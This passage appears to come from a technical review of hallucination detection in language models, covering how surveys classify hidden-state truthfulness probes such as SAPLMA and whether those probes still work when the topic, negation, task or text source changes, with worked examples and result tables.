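Kang and colleagues record training as a separate axis, along with access to the model and the number of samples. Their four axes are better than a single list of families, although two of them fit probes badly. They define the sampling axis by how many answers a method needs to assign a score, and they list semantic entropy probes and HaloScope as needing several. Both need several answers only for training. The table therefore doesn't show the main reason to use a semantic entropy probe, which is that it avoids repeated sampling after training.

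The training axis has two values, yes and no, and Kang and colleagues explain "yes" as relying on a labelled dataset. But semantic entropy probes and HaloScope are trained without truth labels, so a reader with few labelled answers could wrongly rule out both. A third value for such methods would fix this.

Xia and colleagues use a wider class, "latent information", that includes both hidden states and token probabilities. Its methods range from using the probability of an answer to comparing hidden states across several answers, as INSIDE does. Xia and colleagues call the whole class white-box, although Kang and colleagues treat token probabilities as grey-box.

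Among the hidden-state scores in the class, Sriramanan and colleagues' score fits poorly with Xia and colleagues' description of uncertainty as the variance of the answers a model might give to a question. INSIDE samples several answers, so its score could plausibly estimate that variance. Sriramanan and colleagues' score instead uses the covariance of the hidden states within one answer, with a row for each token. It measures how varied the tokens' vectors are, and they can be varied even if the model would repeat the answer word for word every time.

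*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides methods into four classes: token-level methods, confidence that the model states in words, similarity of meaning between answers, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal components produce its output. Probes don't fit the first three classes, so they could only belong to the fourth. The survey describes mechanistic interpretability as emerging and discusses its "potential applications" to measuring uncertainty, which makes it sound less established than the other three.

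SAPLMA fits the name of the fourth class only loosely, because Azaria and Mitchell didn't investigate how the model computes or uses the information their classifier found. Marks and Tegmark's experiments, which swapped hidden states between runs, fit it much better.

The word "training" can also mislead someone who reads these surveys together, because it can refer to training the language model or training the detector. Shorinwa and colleagues place uncertainty methods for neural networks in general on a spectrum from training-based to training-free. They call a method training-free if it leaves the network and its training process unchanged, even if it uses an auxiliary model or additional data. SAPLMA fits that description because it adds a small classifier and keeps the language model's weights fixed. Kang and colleagues, also correctly, list SAPLMA as requiring training, since the classifier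 itself has to be trained.

### One kind of input, several families

Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five families, based on retrieval, uncertainty, embedding, learning and self-consistency. The criteria differ between families. Retrieval describes where a detector gets its evidence, uncertainty describes what it measures, and learning describes how it is built, so a probe can fit more than one of these descriptions.

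As a result, similar designs end up in different categories. HaluNet feeds token probabilities, entropy and hidden states into a small neural network, which learns how to weigh them. PRISM uses a prompt written to make the difference between true and false text clearer in the hidden states, then trains a classifier on them. Alansari and Luqman put HaluNet under uncertainty and PRISM under learning, although both are trained classifiers that read hidden states. They seem to have put HaluNet under uncertainty because its hidden-state input counts as a signal of "semantic uncertainty".

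The learning family includes three more hidden-state detectors, HaluGNN, TSV and MIND. HaluGNN turns each question and answer into a graph, with hidden states as the points and attention weights as the links, and trains a network to classify the graph. TSV adds a learned vector to the model's activations so that truthful and hallucinated answers separate more clearly. The family also includes HaluAgent, a small language model that has almost nothing in common with PRISM except that both were trained. HaluAgent learns to check claims with web search, a calculator and a code interpreter.

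Alansari and Luqman's summary table lets a paper belong to several families. It lists MIND as both learning-based and embedding-based, and HalluShift, which measures shifts in hidden states and attention, as both uncertainty-based and embedding-based. The table is more accurate than the running text, which separates the families more strictly. But they discuss strengths and weaknesses by family, so readers will naturally apply them to every method in that family.

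Alansari and Luqman's general description of uncertainty methods doesn't fit some of the methods in that family. They say these methods are attractive because they rely on the model's confidence instead of labelled datasets, but that they miss errors the model makes confidently. The family includes "uncertainty quantification heads", small networks that take attention maps and token probabilities as input. Alansari and Luqman report that these heads learn from annotated hallucinations, so they do need labels. The heads could also learn to catch some confident errors, if the annotated examples include such errors and the inputs distinguish them.

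The surveys conflict more plainly on Lookback Lens. Alansari and Luqman call it unsupervised and write that it needs no labelled data. Kang and colleagues describe it as a logistic regression trained to predict whether a stretch of text is factual or hallucinated, and give its formula. Their account is more specific and seems more likely to be right. Anyone choosing a detector by whether it needs labels would get opposite answers from the two surveys.

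The embedding family has a different problem, which is that its name is ambiguous. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, and it can come from the model under test or from a separate one. Alansari and Luqman define the family by similarity, on the premise that a faithful output should lie close to its source in a shared space. One of their examples is LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors. Checking a translation with LaBSE requires no access to the system that wrote it, so it's an output-level method.

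However, the weaknesses Alansari and Luqman mention for this family are its reliance on internal model states and the difficulty of choosing the right layer or attention head. Both are difficulties for probes, but neither arises when LaBSE checks a translation, because LaBSE does not use the translator's internal states. The weaknesses they mention therefore belong to a different kind of method from the one their definition describes.

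### Filed by the stage that caused the error

Lamba and colleagues group detection methods by stage of a model's life: data, training or inference, when the model produces answers. They class "model internal state analysis" as a training-related method because, they argue, training can distort how a model represents knowledge, and the model's activations may reveal the distortion.

SAPLMA is the only work they cite under that heading, for the idea that constantly over-active neurons can be related to misaligned concepts, which lead the model to confident false answers. But SAPLMA's classifier takes whole hidden states as input, and Azaria and Mitchell didn't search for over-active neurons.

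The description is closer to another entry in the survey, "layer-wise activation testing". This flags neuron i in layer l when

aᵢ > μ + kσ,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the layer, and k sets the sensitivity. If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation 0.5 and k is 3, the test flags any activation above 1.7. It uses no labels, so nothing in the formula connects an unusually active neuron to a false sentence. SAPLMA needs labels because an activation's size alone doesn't show what it means.

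The case for putting SAPLMA under training is weak. A finished model's hidden states depend on its training, but so do its token probabilities and everything it writes. Lamba and colleagues list token entropy twice, once as a sign of instability learned in training and once as a confidence score at inference. They also put mechanistic interpretability, which examines neuron activations too, under inference. SAPLMA runs on a finished model as it processes a sentence, so a reader can't tell from the training heading when to use a probe.

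Lamba and colleagues classify a study as detection if it detects a hallucination after it has occurred. This definition doesn't fit some other probes, such as Ji and colleagues' risk probe, which is applied to the question before the model has written anything. That probe doesn't fit their definitions of mitigation (improving an existing output) or prevention (changing the data or training process) either.

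This survey also covers truth directions, but as a way to mitigate hallucination. Lamba and colleagues cite inference-time intervention and describe it as a "reinforcement based" adjustment, although it involves no reinforcement learning. The largest gain in their table of mitigation methods is 32.6 points on TruthfulQA, which they credit to "intervention". This matches the improvement that Li, Patel and colleagues reported for Alpaca, but the table cites Self-Checker, an unrelated fact-checking system.

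### Uncertainty, similarity, learned patterns or truth

The heading under which a survey places a probe also implies what the probe measures. In one sentence, Kang and colleagues write that SAPLMA builds on signals of whether a model treats a statement as true or false and that its classifier predicts the "uncertainty of an input query", without commenting on the shift from truth to uncertainty.

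Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity that more data wouldn't remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. As an example of epistemic uncertainty, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. Nothing about the question is random, so better training could remove the error.

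Kang and colleagues evaluate every method by whether it ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, and they hold that this inherently tests epistemic uncertainty. By that standard, any good predictor of errors measures uncertainty. The standard works fairly well for a model's own answers. For example, a model that always gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia lacks knowledge, even though its answer never varies.

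Reading a low probability of truth as high uncertainty works much less well for the sentences that trained SAPLMA. Azaria and Mitchell, rather than the model, wrote "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34." A model that has learned the correct number may be certain that this sentence is false, and a good truth classifier should then give it a very low probability of being true. Treating that probability as a sign of high uncertainty would be backwards, because the model is certain.

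The word "query" is also confusing, because Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a question together with an answer, and SAPLMA scores completed statements rather than questions alone. They also simplify SAPLMA's formula. They describe the classifier as a multi-layer network but print a single weighted sum followed by a logistic function, which is the same formula they print for semantic entropy probes. As printed, the two detectors differ only in their labels, which are true or false for SAPLMA and high or low entropy for semantic entropy probes. This is the most important difference between them, and it is easy to overlook when both are listed under uncertainty.

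The embedding heading implies that a probe measures similarity. SAPLMA doesn't compare a sentence with anything, and neither does MIND once it has been through training. A better fit is the Mahalanobis distance, which Kang and colleagues include in their internal-state class:

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here h is the hidden state of a new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states in a reference set. The score is large when the new input is unlike the reference inputs, after allowing for how much they normally vary. Suppose the vectors have two independent numbers, with variances of 4 and 1. A shift of 2 in the first adds 1 to the distance, while the same shift in the second adds 4. Because the score measures unfamiliarity, a common myth could score low if it resembles the reference text, and a true sentence on an obscure topic could score high.

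"Learning-based" implies the least of all the headings and is probably the most accurate for SAPLMA. It means only that a classifier found something in labelled examples that helps predict the labels, without specifying what.

None of these five surveys has a category for detectors designed to identify truth. They mention the idea only when describing individual methods, as in Alansari and Luqman's description of TSV as a "truthfulness separator vector" and Kang and colleagues' half-sentence on SAPLMA. Many researchers became interested in probes because of the claim that models represent whether a statement is true, but that claim is hard to find for readers who learn the field from the surveys' headings.

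### Classifying the test as well as the detector

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, start from the benchmarks. They argue that a detector's score describes the detector and the benchmark together, and they write it as

S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)], with ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

The detector d receives a prompt x, an output y and any available evidence E. The function Π converts the detector's result into a prediction ℓ̂ in the form the benchmark requires. The metric μ compares ℓ̂ with the benchmark's label ℓ, and E[…] is the average over all examples.

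The method used to convert token scores into a single verdict can decide the outcome. The entity probe from the previous section gave the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. If the benchmark requires one verdict for the phrase and the threshold is 0.5, using the highest score (0.8) flags the phrase, while using the average (0.3) does not.

The surveys cover statements in a model's output that can be true or false. They include internal signals used for detection, and correction methods only if these have an explicit detection step, but they exclude research into the causes of hallucination. SAPLMA therefore falls within their scope when it is applied to text the model has written. Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiments probably don't, because they were designed to locate the hidden states that affect the model's judgement.

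Belikova and Rykov describe benchmarks along three axes. Granularity is the unit that gets a label, such as a whole response, a claim or a stretch of text. Provenance is whether the errors arose naturally, came from deliberately arranged conditions, or were built artificially. Typology is the set of distinctions used in the labels, from yes or no to detailed types of error.

These axes separate probes that other surveys group together. Azaria and Mitchell label whole sentences, in which the errors are mostly artificial. CH-Wang and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues instead label parts of text that a model wrote. CH-Wang and colleagues base their labels on whether a source supports the text, and Obeso and colleagues base theirs on evidence from the web. A probe's score on one of these three tasks is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other two.

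Annotation granularity matters most for probes that score individual tokens. Belikova and Rykov compared one prediction with annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and its score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Human annotators also disagree about span boundaries. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing annotations on the Mu-SHROOM benchmark, both annotators marked the same number of separate spans, but one annotator's spans were narrower and lay inside the other's.

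One paper proposes a metric that gives full credit to a prediction lying entirely inside an annotated region. This is fair to a probe that marks only "02" when an annotator marked "born in 2002", but the metric is very easy to satisfy. In the paper's own check, predictions cut down to a single character covered about 3% of the annotated text and still scored 1.00, compared with 0.057 on a metric based on overlapping characters. The paper recommends the new metric as a complement to existing ones, and using it alone would be unwise.

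SAPLMA's best-known numbers also can't be compared directly, although they look close. Azaria and Mitchell's 83% accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on sentences that the researchers supplied, on topics missing from the training data. The AUROC of 0.850 from Kang and colleagues measures how well the detector ranked a newer model's own answers to trivia questions.

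## Does a probe trained on one dataset work on another?

A truthfulness probe trained on one dataset sometimes works on another, depending mostly on what changes between them. If only the topic of the sentences changes, the probe usually still performs well above chance, provided its training data covered several topics. If the task changes, it often performs no better than guessing. The table gives an example of each kind of shift.

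| What changes | Training example | Test example | Does the probe still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sentences about cities | Sentences about chemical elements | Usually, after training on several topics |
| Negation | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in Australia" | With some models, layers and prompts |
| Task | Trivia questions | Maths problems | Mainly between similar tasks |
| Source of text | Sentences from researchers | Answers the model wrote | Weakly |

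### Early failures

CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes to mark unsupported tokens in summaries, conversations and restaurant descriptions. They found that a probe trained on one of these tasks did not work on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, note that training on two of the tasks and testing on the third also failed.

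Levinstein and Herrmann tried a much smaller change in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA classifier and tested it on negated sentences. Azizian and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at roughly 20%. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as random.

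Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), studied errors in a model's own answers. They trained a separate probe on each of many different question-answering datasets, and the probes failed to generalise to the others.

A probe may fail on a new dataset because it learned a quirk of its training data, or because the language model doesn't represent truth the same way across datasets. Most of the later disagreement is about which explanation is right.

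### Two directions at right angles

A linear probe can be perfect on one task and useless on another even if nothing went wrong in training. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. For trivia, true statements differ from false ones only in having a higher first number, and for arithmetic, only in having a higher second number. Training then gives a trivia probe with weights (1, 0) and an arithmetic probe with weights (0, 1), so each probe ignores the number that separates true from false on the other task.

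| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Trivia probe | Arithmetic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo is in Egypt | true | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Quito is in Ecuador | true | (2, −3) | 2 | −3 |
| Delhi is in Peru | false | (−2, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| Seoul is in Chad | false | (−2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 | true | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| 6 − 1 = 5 | true | (−3, 2) | −3 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | false | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
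| 9 − 3 = 4 | false | (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 |

The trivia probe ranks every true trivia statement above every false one. On arithmetic, it gives the two true sums scores of 3 and −3 and the two false sums scores of 1 and −1. One true sum scores higher than both false sums and the other scores lower than both, so two of the four true-false pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5. The arithmetic probe does equally badly on trivia. In both cases the hidden state contains the answer, but the probe gives the relevant number a weight of zero.

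Researchers compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors w and v, which is w · v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), as they are here.

Orthogonal probes can still work on each other's tasks. If a third task had true statements at (2, 2) and false ones at (−2, −2), both probes would separate them perfectly. A low cosine similarity therefore suggests poor transfer, but only a test on the other dataset can confirm it.

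### New topics

Azaria and Mitchell always tested SAPLMA on a topic missing from its training data, so its 83% accuracy with Llama 2 7B already measured transfer to a new topic. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) with 20 new classifiers per layer and got almost the same average accuracy.

Servedio and colleagues then made the false sentences more plausible than Azaria and Mitchell's, whose random swaps had produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They used the language model to score every possible value by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. They kept a fact only if the true version was among the tenth of candidates with the lowest perplexity, then drew a false version whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one.

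SAPLMA classifiers trained on the original sentences averaged 74% accuracy on the new ones, compared with 83% on the original sentences for the same five topics. Accuracy on animals fell from 79% to 58%. The random swaps had evidently made the original test easier, but on average the classifiers still did far better than guessing on topics they hadn't seen.

The number of training topics seems to matter a lot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, trained SAPLMA on one topic at a time and tested it on the other five. With the chat version of Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 66% at the last layer. At the middle layer it was 58%, compared with the 83% Azaria and Mitchell had reached there after training on five topics. The two studies used different versions of the model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the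 25-point gap is hard to explain by that alone.

The directions also varied by topic. At the last layer, Zhang and colleagues found cosine similarities ranging from 0.25 (between cities and inventions) to 0.70 (between animals and scientific facts). A classifier trained only on cities can fit patterns peculiar to cities, whereas training on five topics requires a pattern that works for all of them.

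### Negated sentences

Negation is a good test because it reverses the label but barely changes the words. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and adding "not" makes it false. A probe that had learned only whether the city and the country belong together would classify every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

Bao and colleagues suspected that Levinstein and Herrmann's result was due more to the language models than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain sentences about six topics, one topic at a time, and tested each on negated sentences about the same topic. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are adequate and that weaker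 models lack a consistent truth direction.

The trend supports them, but the test was easy to pass. A probe only needed an average AUROC above 0.5, so one that scored 0.55 would pass despite being almost useless as a detector.

Whether a probe works on another dataset can also depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain sentences about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they ranked almost every pair of one true and one false sentence backwards, like the imaginary probe that checks only whether the city and country match. Probes from the middle layers worked well on negated sentences too.

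An earlier paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, *Truth Is Universal* (2024), proposed that models use two directions, one that separates true from false regardless of wording and one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. The two-direction account may therefore describe only one stage of the model's processing.

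Bao and colleagues took their hidden states from layers 12 and 13 of the two Llama-3.1-8B models, close to this changeover, so later layers might have given better results. But layer choice can't explain the whole pattern, because Llama-2-7B has the same number of layers and failed on every topic when they probed it at the same depth.

Even Llama 2 7B may contain more usable information than these tests found. Zhang and colleagues trained SAPLMA on plain sentences, using the last layer of the chat version, and it classified only 49% of negated sentences correctly. When they put each sentence inside a question asking whether it accurately reflects the truth, accuracy rose to 73%. A difference-of-means probe improved much less, from 49% to 55%. These results weaken the argument that the inconsistency lies in the model, because the same model's hidden states were more consistent when the prompt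 asked about truth.

A simpler remedy is to train the probe on negated sentences as well as plain ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this helped, although their probes still lost accuracy on other datasets.

### New tasks

Azizian and colleagues tested whether truth directions for different tasks are orthogonal. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to judge the answers. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the answer. Probes trained on any one of three factual question datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on the other two. Probes mostly failed to transfer between these datasets and the biomedical questions of BioASQ or the two sets of school mathematics problems. Results were similar for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

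The cosine similarity between probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. Azizian and colleagues call the pairs below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is too strong. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so probes with a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would have a good deal in common.

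Pairs of probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. Similarity therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Azizian and colleagues treat the geometry as the cause of the failures, but with a correlation of this size, other causes could also contribute, such as differences in how hard the datasets are.

They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the hidden state's numbers as possible. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. The low overlap is some evidence that the probes rely on different parts of the hidden state, but it isn't conclusive, because when several numbers carry the same information, it may be arbitrary which of them a sparse probe uses.

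Dubanowska and colleagues found a more complete failure. They trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions that models wrote from supplied material, and human annotators marked the hallucinations. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages. These are the AUROCs with Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
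| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

ReDeEP compares how much the model attends to the supplied text with how much its feed-forward networks change its predictions. The sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a longer list of features, most of them zero.

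The RAGTruth column exaggerates the drop, because a detector can score well on the combined benchmark partly by recognising which of its three tasks an answer belongs to. Within single tasks, logistic regression scored 0.64 to 0.69. Even compared with those scores, its 0.51 on SQuAD shows that it lost nearly all its ability to detect hallucinations. Training on only the question-answering portion of RAGTruth gave the same 0.51 on SQuAD, so matching the broad type of task was not enough for the detector to transfer.

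Transfer can also work in only one direction, so one successful test is little evidence that the reverse will work. Dubanowska and colleagues ran ReDeEP on Llama 3 8B with settings tuned on either RAGTruth or Dolly, another dataset with supplied text. Using Dolly's settings on RAGTruth lowered the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.72, but using RAGTruth's settings on Dolly lowered it from 0.62 to 0.50.

Whether a probe works on another dataset may depend more on the difficulty of the task than on its subject. Poulis and colleagues built sets of statements that take more and more steps to check, some about the locations of cities and some about arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple sentences about cities, but it did much worse on sums with two operations and worse still on sums with three.

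Similarly, a probe trained on simple counting statements failed on harder ones. The simple statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille," which the model can check by looking at each city separately. The harder statements listed five cities, so the model had to keep count. On these, the probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of only 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained a usable signal that the two-city probe didn't detect. The five-city statements were also longer, so sentence length may explain part of the drop.

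These results seem to conflict with those of Azizian and colleagues, whose mathematics probes were isolated from their factual ones. But the tasks were quite different. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers to word problems, while Poulis and colleagues used finished equations that the model only had to read.

### From supplied sentences to the model's own answers

Labelled sentences are easier to collect than labelled answers from a model, so Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on sentences could judge answers. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on short factual statements, then applied them to multiple-choice questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and to answers the model had generated for TriviaQA. Accuracy generally improved when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, the probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

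The practical gain on TriviaQA was modest. Overall, 55.3% of the model's answers were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. So, as a filter, it would keep about 93% of the correct answers but still let about 65% of the wrong ones through to users.

Servedio and colleagues got worse results with older models. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept only the questions that the model being tested answered correctly about half the time. They then trained SAPLMA on answers to questions from 13 of the 14 quiz websites in the dataset and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out a different website each time. At the best layer, average accuracy was 59% with Llama 2 7B and 58% with OPT-6.7B. SAPLMA trained on Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences also transferred poorly.

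The 59% seems to reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a failure to transfer from one kind of text to another, since the model wrote both the training and test answers. On an ordinary trivia dataset, a probe can do fairly well by recognising questions the model usually gets wrong. Here each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the probe had to distinguish between answers to the same question.

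Long texts differ from benchmark answers in even more ways. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 7,000 answers from seven benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers. They then had three models write texts about 500 people, places, works and events. They split these texts into single claims and scored each one with the probes, which had not been trained on any of them.

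With Qwen-3-8B, some of the benchmark-trained probes were among the best methods on average. With Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, methods that need no training were often as good or better. Several probes performed close to chance on some subjects. Srey and colleagues recommend such probes as a starting point for anyone with no labelled claims. That seems about right, but their results don't support using one without oversight on a new kind of text.

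### Training on many datasets

If a probe fits the quirks of one dataset, training it on many should help it work on others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that it does. A hyperplane is the flat boundary where a linear probe's score crosses its threshold, and a universal one would separate true from false on every task.

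The first probe, for Llama 2 7B Chat, was trained only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarisation and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% with logistic regression and 70% with a difference-of-means probe, compared with 65% for asking the model. The difference-of-means probe reached 77% with Mistral-7B and 74% with Llama 2 13B, the latter barely better than the 73% from asking the model.

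The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Adding more kinds of task generally raised the probe's accuracy, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

This is a real improvement, though 70% is weak support for a universal hyperplane. Adding training examples from the eight test datasets raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 69% to 79%, so a good deal of what helps a probe is still specific to each dataset. Most of the wrong answers were incorrect multiple-choice options or were written by GPT-4 Turbo, which Liu and colleagues asked for convincing falsehoods. These may be easier to detect than mistakes made by the model being probed.

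Azizian and colleagues did use the model's own mistakes, and mixing datasets helped them much less. A probe trained on six of their datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six other probes also did worse, even though they chose the weights using labels from the seventh dataset, so the seventh probe's direction was not just a combination of the others. A more complex network with 16 small expert probes did no better than a single linear probe.

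A probe trained on all seven datasets together was only slightly worse than seven separate probes. It also did about as well as a probe made by adding the seven probes' weights together. In the toy example, adding the trivia and arithmetic probes gives weights of (1, 1), and this combined probe has an AUROC of 0.875 on each task, counting a tie as half. It works on both because each task contributed its own direction, so it may not work on a third task.

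The two studies are compatible if models have a weak truth signal that many tasks share and stronger signals specific to each task. A probe would then have a better chance of finding the shared signal with 41 datasets than with six. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies also used different models, labels and measures.

Setting a threshold for a new task is also a problem, even for a probe that ranks answers fairly well. Azizian and colleagues tried to make their probes accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a dataset left out of training. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of tests. A cautious calibration method designed for several tasks cut the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

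### Changing what the probe reads

Other remedies change the probe's input instead of adding datasets. PRISM, the method from Zhang and colleagues, reads the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks whether the statement is true. To choose the prompt, they had GPT-4o write ten versions and measured how much of the hidden states' variation lay along the truth direction θ:

R = θᵀΣθ / (‖θ‖² × trace Σ).

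Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and its trace is their total variance. If the total variance is 20 and the variance along θ is 3, R is 0.15. The best prompt raised R from 0.07 to 0.15 on average across the six topics.

With this prompt, the average accuracy of SAPLMA on new topics rose from 66% to 77% with Llama 2 7B Chat, and from 69% to 80% with the 13B version. The truth directions for different topics also became more alike. For example, the cosine similarity between the directions for cities and inventions rose from 0.25 to more than 0.8 with a similar prompt. Accuracy on statements joined by "and" rose from 52% to 75% with the 7B model, but accuracy on those joined by "or" stayed near chance, at 53%.

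Zhang and colleagues present PRISM as needing labelled data from only one domain. But in these experiments they chose the prompt using labels from all six topics, including the ones they tested on. This probably made little difference, because all ten prompts raised the difference-of-means probe from 56% to between 69% and 77%.

A probe needs the same prompt in training and in use. Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement was correct made the truth directions for simple facts nearly perpendicular to those found without the question. Probes trained without the question failed at some layers when it was present. For probes trained on one-step sums, asking the question raised average AUROC on simple facts from 0.96 to 1.0, but it did not fix the failures on counting or multi-step arithmetic.

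Question-answer orthogonal decomposition (QAOD) removes information about the question from the hidden state of the answer. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, reasoned that much of the difference between datasets comes from their questions. They take the hidden state at the end of the question, h_Q, and the one at the end of the answer, h_A, and compute

v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] h_Q.

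If h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), the part of h_A that points along h_Q is (3, 0), and subtracting it from h_A leaves v = (0, 1). A small neural network then classifies v, using selected numbers from several layers.

Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested them on BioASQ. The table compares the detectors' AUROCs on BioASQ with those of SINdex, an output-level method that samples ten answers and checks how closely they agree in meaning.

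| Model | SAPLMA, trained elsewhere | QAOD, trained elsewhere | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

QAOD recovers most of the performance SAPLMA loses in transfer. When trained on BioASQ, SAPLMA scored between 0.757 and 0.832. SINdex was slightly better than the transferred QAOD on every model, but it needs ten answers instead of one. All of these figures come from one random seed and one target dataset. QAOD also differs from SAPLMA in how it selects layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the question.

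A second version of QAOD keeps the question's hidden state as an extra input. It was the best detector on all four datasets when training and test data matched, but it transferred less well to BioASQ, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74. Information about the question makes detection worse when the test questions don't resemble the training questions.

Srey and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 19 kinds of input on seven benchmarks. Simple linear probes on hidden states or attention were hard to beat on data similar to their training data, and 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough to train useful ones. Their advantage narrowed considerably on new datasets, especially when the task also changed. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse.

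The inputs that held up better were mostly short summaries of the model's activity. One is circular variance, which measures how much the hidden state's direction changes from layer to layer:

circular variance = 1 − ‖average over layers of h̄ / ‖h̄‖‖,

where h̄ is a layer's average hidden state over the answer. It is 0 if every layer's vector points the same way and approaches 1 if they point in conflicting directions. Srey and colleagues combined it with a second measure of spread across layers and with the entropy of the token probabilities. A classifier with three inputs has far fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of a dataset than one with thousands. Another input that transferred comparatively well was the average of the ten highest token probabilities at each step, which doesn't use hidden states at all.

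## Do probes find anything that output-level methods miss?

Probes seem to catch some errors that output-level methods miss, but fewer than their published scores suggest. In the most careful comparison so far, adding a probe to a strong output-level detector raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 to 0.04. Surveys often report much larger gaps between the two kinds of method. Some of those gaps come from benchmarks that leak the label, and others from comparing a trained probe with an untrained output-level method.

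### How a benchmark can give away the label

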